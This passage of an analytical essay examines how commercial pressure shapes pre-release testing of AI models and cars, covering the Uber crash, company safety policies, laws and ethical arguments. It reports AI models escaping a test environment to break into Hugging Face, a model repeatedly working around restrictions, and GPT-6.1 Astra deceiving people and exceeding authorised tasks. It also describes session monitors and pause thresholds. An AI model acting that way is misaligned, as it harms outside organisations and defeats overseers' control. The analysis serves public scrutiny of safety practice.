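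In July 2026, AI models under test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also attacked other organisations. Axios reported the Hugging Face break-in at the time.

The emails are unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive, which outsiders usually have to infer from the timing of a release. In them, executives reportedly answered a specific safety request by citing the release date. Reporters read the exchange, so their account doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

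The link between the emails and the breach is weaker. The Times did not report that the employees had written about the same models or the same kind of test. A monitor might also have missed the break-in or noticed it too late. Granting the employees' request does seem less disruptive than a delay, because monitoring can run alongside the tests once it is set up. The executives may have feared that setting it up, or investigating its alarms, would take days.

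*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a related problem. During limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for long periods repeatedly worked around restrictions in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the ones they missed were minor. The company then restored limited access.

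The post concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should start with limited, closely watched use. This is a good argument, but it depends on close monitoring, which the two employees had said was missing from the tests. The post does not mention Hugging Face, so it doesn't establish whether the new monitor covered the test that went wrong. OpenAI told the Times that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

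### Uber's fatal test drive

Testing self-driving cars can also endanger bystanders. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in late 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the label changed, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second because the engineers had built in a delay to prevent false alarms from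 causing sudden braking. At about 44 miles per hour, the car travelled roughly 20 metres in that second.

Uber had removed or weakened two other protections. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but it had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017. On the night of the crash, the operator was watching a television programme on a phone.

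The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, and also faulted Arizona's oversight. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

The board's statement of causes does not mention commercial pressure, and the evidence for it comes only from press reports. The New York Times reported within days of the crash that the unit had been preparing to show its cars to Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and hoped to offer rides without drivers by the end of the year. The cars were struggling to go 13 miles without a human taking over, while those of Google's sister company Waymo averaged about 5,600 miles in California. Business Insider reported later in 2018 that managers had wanted a smoother ride for the demonstration and that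 this had influenced the limits on sudden braking. A delay that prevents false alarms also has an ordinary engineering purpose, so the commercial and engineering explanations are hard to separate.

Uber stopped its road tests after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and resumed them nine months later in Pittsburgh with two people in each car. It removed the one-second delay before emergency braking and left Volvo's automatic braking system on. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Prosecutors charged the car's operator but not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

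The investigation reached firmer conclusions about the failure than anyone has reached about the chatbots, because the board could require Uber to hand over the car's data and the company's internal procedures. The board could still explain far more about how the safeguards failed than about why managers had accepted the risk.

### What six chosen cases leave out

Five of these six cases became public because something went wrong or because staff complained. The sixth, the code red, drew attention because the rivalry with Google was already news. Companies may have rushed many other releases without visible harm, and may have delayed many others over testers' concerns that proved unfounded.

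Looking only at releases that failed can make haste seem more dangerous than it is. Suppose developers rush 40 of every 100 releases, and 5 percent of releases fail badly whether rushed or not. Two rushed releases and three careful ones would then fail, and a journalist investigating the failures would find haste in 40 percent of them. If rushing tripled the risk, six rushed releases and three careful ones would fail, and that share would be 67 percent. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how many of the successful releases were rushed, and nobody collects that figure.

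Journalists and lawyers also search harder for ignored emails and early complaints after a failure, and in a large company they will usually find some. They might find just as many if they searched as hard after a successful launch.

Harm that nobody traces to an AI model causes an error in the opposite direction. If a hurried test misses a weakness that criminals later exploit, the victims may never learn that an AI model was involved, and the release will count as a success.

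OpenAI appears in five of the six cases, counting its warnings about Bing, but this doesn't show that it is the most careless developer. It has the best-known chatbot and many former employees who talk to the press. It also published a frank account of its worst update, which gave critics more information than they get from companies that publish nothing.

OpenAI could partly fill the gap for its own products. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025, and expert testers presumably had doubts about more than one of them. If those doubts usually proved unfounded, the decision to launch in April was more reasonable than it looks now.

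## Promises, laws and decisions that hold releases back

A developer can protect itself against commercial pressure by promising to hold back any model that is not safe enough. The promise matters most when keeping it is expensive, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite it. Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their safety policies, and the old versions are still public. In 2026 both companies also delayed training or releases at some cost to themselves.

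### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made the clearest early promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and listed safeguards for each level. If the company became able to build stronger models before it had the matching safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". A footnote added that another company's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

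The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also set some numbers for testing, which later versions removed. The changelog in the current version records most of the changes.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of risks | At least every three months | At least every six months | A risk report every three to six months, with an update for much stronger models |
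| Elicitation | 1 percent of compute | Effort to match that of likely attackers | "Significant effort" to investigate risks |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Pause training or delay release | Promise to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |

Anthropic defended the longer interval by saying that the three-month schedule had made teams test often when they should have tested thoroughly. It also admitted that its latest evaluations had been three days late and that some had not used basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It considered the resulting risk small.

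That is a reasonable case for the longer interval, but a weaker one for dropping the 1 percent rule. Hugging Face estimates that a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million to train, so 1 percent would be $500,000 to $1 million. Matching the effort of likely attackers could well cost more. But an auditor can check much more easily whether a company spent 1 percent than whether it tried as hard as an imagined attacker.

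The 2026 rewrite drew more attention because it ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise that Anthropic will follow the industry-wide list on its own. Its main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

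Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. The first was that the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the studies finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the third was that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build without government help.

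In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Developers rarely name competition as a reason for weakening a safety promise. The statement is good evidence that commercial pressure affected the policy, though it doesn't show that Anthropic shortened any test.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race against even one competitor without strong safeguards, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the fewest precautions.

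The policy contains some protection for that case. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the company's independent trust must approve it. Later versions add that Anthropic remains free to pause at any time and would "strongly consider" doing so, but they no longer commit the company to pausing.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. But he credited it for saying so openly, which he thinks is much better than quietly changing the policy just before a launch.

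### What other developers say about rivals

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, days after the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing times. The clause says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

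Fortune reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The public announcement is its best feature, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little risk. OpenAI also has to stay above the rival's standard, but the least careful company determines how low that standard is.

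The April 2025 wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 about its legal duties, left it in place. In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Constantin (2026) described the revision as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version or invoked the competitor clause.

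The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a vaguer exception. It recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company adopts them, and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what other companies do. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not promise to make an announcement if it used this exception.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta could argue that its own does not uniquely enable the attack. With version 3.0, Anthropic therefore joined three competitors whose policies already let other companies' behaviour affect their own precautions.

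### OpenAI slows training in August 2026

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training after an accident in which its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. This was the company's first costly delay of 2026. Separately, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

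For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post on August 18. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training efforts. That description is slightly too broad, because some work on Astra continued under stricter security.

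This delay did allow more testing. OpenAI attacked its own research systems to look for weaknesses, and ran smaller training experiments and evaluations before deciding whether to start the large training run. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Staff are expected to stop the work if the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security limit and they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

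OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. That partly supports the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring of models under test, although nobody has shown that their warnings were about those runs.

The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but did not give a sum. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That percentage applies only to the monitored work and is unrelated to the company's 2023 pledge.

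Commercial motives could explain much of this. A company whose models have just attacked another business needs to reassure customers and regulators. The new controls also protect its own network. The pause would be stronger evidence of restraint if it had come before the break-in.

OpenAI decided on August 7 that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. The model went on sale on September 3, only 27 days after the first finding.

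### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had decided against it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

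This is the clearest public case of a frontier developer's own tests stopping a planned release. In April 2025, OpenAI had launched an update to GPT-4o even though its expert testers were uneasy about it. This time the warning came from formal tests, which are harder to dismiss than testers' impressions, and the company acted on it.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), roughly two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. OpenAI presumably spent the extra time on both repairs and new tests, but it has given no breakdown. The most useful evidence would be both models' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, obtained with the same methods, because a developer can also get a better result by changing the test.

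Outsiders can't calculate what the decision cost because OpenAI's accounts are still confidential. The company lost some ground to Anthropic, which released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. But GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old when the news broke, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell and gave up only the extra sales an upgrade would have brought.

OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to hold the model back. Companies don't want to buy an agent that lies about its work or goes beyond its instructions. Another incident soon after the Hugging Face break-in would have been very damaging, especially for a firm preparing a possible share listing. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a model with faults its customers would notice. It is weaker evidence that the company would hold back a model that served its customers well but put other people at risk.

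OpenAI has since tightened its rules further, at least on paper. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It also began letting four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards.

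### Anthropic's delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its files from theft. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

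Because the next model did not exist yet, the delay could not add time to test it, but it may improve the testing indirectly. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety work. If some of them build better tests before January, testers can use those tests when the first checkpoints arrive.

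If the release is also delayed by six weeks, the weekly estimates based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue imply a loss of about $170 million to $850 million. The actual loss could be much lower because smaller experiments continue during the delay and the company can use the idle processors to serve customers. It could also be higher if a rival takes the lead and keeps it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

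The benefit to the world looks small by comparison. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and depends on its assumptions, but it is plausible because other companies keep training and Anthropic's own research continues. It measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so the delay could be worth far more than the estimate implies if it prevents someone from stealing the AI model.

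Anthropic announced two other restrictions at the same time. One was a pause on the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Because the launch depends on a test result instead of a date, the company has a reason to test properly and quickly. It also has a reason to accept an easy test, and it decides for itself when the filters are good enough. Nobody can estimate the cost of this pause without knowing how long it will last.

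The third measure, a trial, is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making AI more capable. METR had the same length of time, 10 business days, with Claude Mythos 5.1, so an outside evaluator could in principle finish a similar review before Anthropic uses the model to help build its successor. In Qi's model of release timing, a wait does little good unless someone uses it to look for problems. The wait presumably slows Anthropic's research somewhat but doesn't directly reduce its sales.

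Anthropic could have done all this for commercial reasons. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A leader gains if everyone slows down, because its lead lasts longer. Better security also protects the company's most valuable asset, and keeping a model private stops rivals from copying it by training on its answers.

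These motives explain the call for a general slowdown better than they explain the training delay, because a company that slows down alone gives up its lead. The delay fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a developer with a comfortable lead takes more precautions. If that is the reason for it, Anthropic might stop holding back once a competitor releases a strong model. As far as outsiders can tell, the delay was also voluntary, so the company can easily reverse it.

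### Laws that require disclosure and laws that require testing

Some of these promises have become law. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, notes that companies' safety policies served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Most of the resulting duties are to publish information, and few address how much a company must test.

| Rule | What it requires | Largest penalty | Timing |
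|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments with new models | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, including by adversarial testing | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
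| White House Accord | Set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | None, as it is voluntary | Deadline of December 31, 2026 |

California's law requires a large developer to write a framework and follow it, but the developer chooses the wording. A developer that promises a month of testing and takes a week breaks the law, while one that promises "appropriate" testing might comply with a week. The developer can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Making promises legally binding could therefore make developers more likely to keep them, but also lead developers to promise less.

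Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal compliance. Their better-known safety policies go beyond these documents in places, and those extra promises, including any stricter testing rules, may not be enforceable under SB 53.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law follows California's approach.

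Only the EU AI Act requires the testing itself. It doesn't set a number of hours or a budget, and under its Code of Practice, resources need only be "adequate".

The penalties in California and Europe differ even more than the duties. The lowest estimate based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue puts the cost of a week's delay at $28 million, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about six hours of delay. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. A European fine of 3 percent of that would be roughly $1 billion, equal to between 7 and 35 weeks of delay, depending on the estimate used. Even after a company accounts for its chance of getting caught, only the European fine is large enough to affect a launch date by itself. In California, bad publicity and lawsuits probably matter more than the fine.

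### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI) is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

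The Accord is unusual because it covers staff as well as documents. xAI, now part of SpaceX, reportedly had a safety team of two or three for most of 2025, so a serious commitment to staffing could change a lot there. But a team of two would satisfy a rule that only requires a team to exist. The companies also have to hire their auditors before the standards are ready, so it is hard to know whether they have hired the right ones. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

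Congress has not passed any of the main proposals for stricter federal rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
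- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm that their models do to outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI, making pre-release testing of such systems irrelevant.

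The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problems that testers report. Evaluators inside a company would not depend on its goodwill for access, and they could start testing during training. If developers were liable to outsiders, they would have to pay for harm that their customers don't care about. Amodei's essay also proposes laws on testing, auditing and evaluators inside companies, so at least one developer would accept some of these measures.

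### When a review deadline passes

A government that reviews models before release needs a time limit, because a slow reviewer could otherwise keep a safe and useful product off the market indefinitely. The rule for a missed deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. If the US Food and Drug Administration misses its deadline for reviewing a new drug, the drug stays off the market. Under the opposite rule, the developer may go ahead unless the government objects in time.

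In a June 2026 comment, the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, pointed out that under the second kind of rule, a developer can release a model the government never tested if the evaluator doesn't have enough staff to finish by the deadline.

Suppose a government institute has two teams, each team takes 21 days to review a model, and a review can hold back a release for at most 30 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two on day 21, two more on day 42 and the last on day 63. Three of the five could therefore go on sale on day 30 without a completed review, even though everyone has followed the rules. To finish all five in time, the institute would need five teams, and most of them would have nothing to do in a quiet month.

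Developers could exploit such a rule by submitting models when the institute is busy or by answering its questions slowly. The institute might also review every model hastily, which would meet the deadline and fill in the records but make the reviews less useful. Carpenter and colleagues' study of drugs approved just before a deadline suggests that this is a danger even when the reviewers have no product to sell.

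A law could pause the time limit while the institute waits for answers, or extend it when the institute can show that it has a backlog. It could also treat silence from the institute as a refusal, as in drug regulation. Developers would then lose sales when the institute was short of staff, which would at least give them a reason to lobby for a bigger institute. But the same rule would let a government delay a model by underfunding the institute.

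## Ethical arguments about trading user safety for commercial goals

Every developer eventually stops testing and accepts the remaining risks. The ethical dispute is about which risks it may accept, who has to bear them, and whether revenue or a rival's launch justifies accepting them. Critics mostly object to how a company treats particular people, while defenders mostly point to the overall benefits and harms, so the two sides often don't answer each other's arguments.

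### Consent, and people who never chose the product

Some critics compare early release to a medical experiment. They argue that a company that releases a model partly to learn how it fails is experimenting on its users. Nobody may experiment on people without their informed consent, and users can't give it because they don't know what the company left untested. If these premises are true, the release wrongs users even if no accident follows. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that humanity had become a guinea pig in a large experiment, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026).

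The best reply is that companies learn something from every new product, and nobody signs a consent form before driving a new car. Most adults also know that chatbots make mistakes. This reply holds for faults that users expect, but not for faults the company has found, or tests it has skipped, without telling them. Gaynell Gavin makes this point about the Ford Pinto, a car she once owned, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Economists who assume that buyers of small cars are unwilling to pay for more safety are presuming that those buyers know the risk. Gavin heard about it from her mother, more than three years after her own Pinto was written off.

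By this standard, OpenAI's unannounced GPT-4o update of April 2025 is harder to defend than a preview for volunteers. A short, plain warning about untested uses would answer much of the objection for adults, though a 200-page system card probably would not. A child's agreement counts for little with either form of disclosure.

Users' consent to a product's risks does not cover people who never use it. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms patients who had no say in its release and get no share of the revenue. Critics argue that it is wrong to endanger others for one's own gain without their agreement, so a company may not take such risks on its own authority. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expects AI companies to expose the public to danger on a scale never seen before. Bengio told the UN Security Council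 in September 2026 that it faced a threat none of its members would choose (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

Taken literally, the premise that no one may be put at risk without their consent would forbid driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. People tolerate this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from cars, drivers carry insurance, and elected governments set the rules. A developer can make the same defence for a model whose risks are similarly modest and covered by similar rules, but not for the dangers that some of its own staff describe. In a post quoted in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. That estimate covers the whole technology, so it is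 of little use for judging the risk of skipping one test on one model, but no insurer could cover such a loss and no public has voted to accept the risk.

This objection differs from the economic one about externalities, which is that companies test too little because others bear the harm. A company could do the amount of testing that maximises total welfare and still be unfair to the people who bear the remaining risk.

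### Judging one's own tests

A company makes money if its model passes testing, and people tend to reach the verdict that suits them, even when they are trying to be fair. Critics conclude that the company should not have the final say. Jasper Jackson argued in Transformer in September 2026 that scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra looked like a good call, but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it.

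In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio cites his own experience as evidence that sincere people play down warnings that threaten their work. He recalls that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that he could keep doing the work he loved. Bengio had no launch date to meet, so someone with a launch date and unvested shares has more reasons than he did to find a worrying result unconvincing.

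Developers can answer that they know their models best, can test them during training, and will lose customers if a test misses something. Outsiders have interests too. Evaluators need developers to give them access, and Benton, who calls for independent assessments, was about to join METR, which carries them out. These are good reasons to let a developer run most of the tests, but they give less reason to let it decide alone what the results mean. American drug companies pay for and run their own trials, but the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the drugs can be sold.

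### Promises that others rely on

When a company promises to put safety first, customers buy from it, researchers join it, and lawmakers may decide not to regulate it. If the company knows it isn't funding the promised work, they are all relying on a false promise. This is wrong even if no accident follows. Frimpong describes research on "ethics washing" in which scholars make a similar charge, and some argue that voluntary ethics programmes help companies avoid stricter regulation.

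Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had joined mainly because the company was known for safety, according to Antonin. His case shows how much people can rely on such a reputation. In its report on his resignation, *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), The Straits Times noted that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause.

Breaking a promise is different from lying, however. A company can make a promise sincerely, find that it can't keep it, and say so. Anthropic announced its change openly, so people who relied on the old pledge could at least reconsider. The charge of deception better fits OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power, if Fortune's sources were right that the company kept refusing its safety team's requests while the pledge stood. To prove deception, a critic would need to show what executives knew when they made or repeated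 the promise.

Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. If he is right, the public can get a false impression even though nobody has lied. The company then owes people a prompt correction, including on the recruitment pages that quote the old promise.

### What Ford's memo priced

Any decision to stop testing puts an implicit price on the harm that more testing would have prevented. The standard example of a company doing this badly is a Ford memo known for its connection with the Pinto. In Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the magazine claimed that Ford had delayed a cheap repair for years because a cost-benefit analysis showed that letting people burn was more profitable. The magazine also printed the calculation, as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

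| Item | Number | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137 million |

Ford's safety engineers wrote the memo in 1973 to persuade the federal regulator not to adopt a stricter fuel-system rule. Its heading refers to a "static rollover test", and it counted fires after cars had rolled over. The popular reading confuses these with the Pinto's notorious fires, which followed rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million cars and light trucks were roughly a year's sales for the whole American industry, and the $200,000 was the regulator's own estimate of what a traffic death cost society. Ford was not comparing the price of a part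 with the price of settling lawsuits. The memo also cannot explain the Pinto's original design, because the car had been on sale since September 1970.

Ford isn't cleared by any of this, because the stronger moral complaint is that it knew about the Pinto's fire risk and its customers did not. That complaint doesn't depend on the memo. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* cites testimony by Harold Copp, a former executive in charge of crash tests. He said that top management had approved the car knowing that it could catch fire in slow rear-end collisions and that repairs would cost very little. Within months of the launch, Ford crashed a standard Pinto backwards into a wall at 21 miles per hour, and the fuel filler pipe came out of the tank and fuel leaked.

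Pricing a risk of death is not wrong in itself. Governments do it when they decide how much to spend on a safer road, and a company that refuses to name a price still sets one when it stops testing. But the price can be far too low. The benefits of the safety change in Ford's 1973 memo would have matched its cost if the engineers had valued each death at about $689,000. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) recommends that companies use about $9 million, or around $1.7 million in 1973 prices, based on how much people demand for accepting small risks. People were poorer in 1973 and would have demanded less, but even half that amount would have justified the change.

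Viscusi also wants legal protection for companies that analyse risks honestly. Jurors who have seen the victim tend to think the accident was foreseeable, and lawyers used a memo about fuel fires against General Motors as well. Companies may learn from this not to write anything down. An AI developer has the same reason not to record that it expects, say, a 1 percent chance of a serious accident, although outsiders could judge its decision much better with that record.

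Putting a price on harm is wrong when a company counts only what it expects to pay in court, because it then ignores harm to people who can't prove what caused it. It is also wrong to use the calculation to justify hiding a danger. The $9 million value for a life comes from people who know about a risk and accept it for more money, so it is of little use in deciding what a company may do to people who don't know about the risk.

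### Gradual release and the value of more tests

The most practical defence of early release is that some faults appear only when many people use a system. A developer can start with a small group, watch closely, and fix faults before they reach more people. If so, a gradual release is safer than a long laboratory test followed by a launch to everyone. OpenAI made a similar argument in its July 2026 post on long-horizon models.

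This works only if the first group is small, somebody notices the harm and traces it to the model, and the company acts on what it learns. Microsoft's trial of its Bing chatbot in India was small, but the company didn't act on what it learned. The argument also supports only a gradual release, so a company that gives a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the first day can't use it.

Releasing a system and learning from its failures fails completely as an approach when nobody can undo the harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point to more than 1,000 recorded incidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars and biased lending decisions. Companies and regulators can learn from these, although that is little comfort to the people already hurt. Grey and Segerie contrast them with catastrophes from which humanity would never recover, after which nobody could use the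 lessons. A developer therefore needs to rule out the worst outcomes before even a small release, because one user among a few hundred could be looking for help with a pathogen.

Another defence of limiting testing is that tests find the easy faults first. Each further week of testing finds fewer faults but costs about as much as the week before, so at some point the company should stop. OpenAI came close to making this argument in its 2025 reply to the Financial Times. Returns do diminish this way within a single test. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, the first 10,000 simulated conversations have a 63 percent chance of revealing it. The next 10,000 add 23 percentage points, and the 10,000 after that add 9.

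Diminishing returns are a reason to stop testing only if testers have already looked for the right kinds of fault and the remaining faults are mild. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so repeating its existing tests would have added almost nothing, while the first hour of a suitable test might have added a lot. When a fault could be severe, even a small reduction in risk can be worth as much as the delay costs. If one more week of testing makes a $100 billion disaster a tenth of a percentage point less likely, it prevents $100 million of expected damage, which is within the $28 million to $142 million that a week's delay might cost Anthropic.

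### A month's delay in numbers

Defenders of early release also argue that delay harms people. If a new model would help people, they go without that help during each month of testing, and they matter as much as the people an accident would hurt. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

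The argument that delaying a release harms users depends on the new model being better than what people can already use, because they lose only the improvement. Waiting a month for a slightly better programming assistant does most customers little harm, since they still have last month's. But if a new model can diagnose a fatal disease, people could die because of a month's delay, so irreversible harm can count against delay as well as against release. The argument is weakest when a company holds back its model for a business reason, such as a marketing campaign, but talks about suffering patients only when testers ask for time.

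Suppose that a company can release a model now or test it for another month. All the figures are invented:

- The model would give each of 50 million users an extra $10 of benefit a month, so delay costs them $500 million.
- The company would lose $100 million in profit.
- The extra month of testing would cut the chance of an accident from 3 to 2 percent. The accident would do $40 billion of damage, so testing prevents $400 million of expected harm.

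Delay costs $600 million and prevents $400 million of harm, so releasing now is better by $200 million. Delay would be better only if testing cut the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The table shows the expected effect of releasing now instead of a month later for two versions of the accident. In the first, the model gives bad financial advice and its users bear all the damage. In the second, criminals use the model to shut down a region's power supply, and the damage falls on four million residents who don't use the model.

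| Group | Users bear the harm | Outsiders bear the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | +$100 million | +$500 million |
| Company | +$100 million | +$100 million |
| Outsiders | 0 | −$400 million |
| Total | +$200 million | +$200 million |

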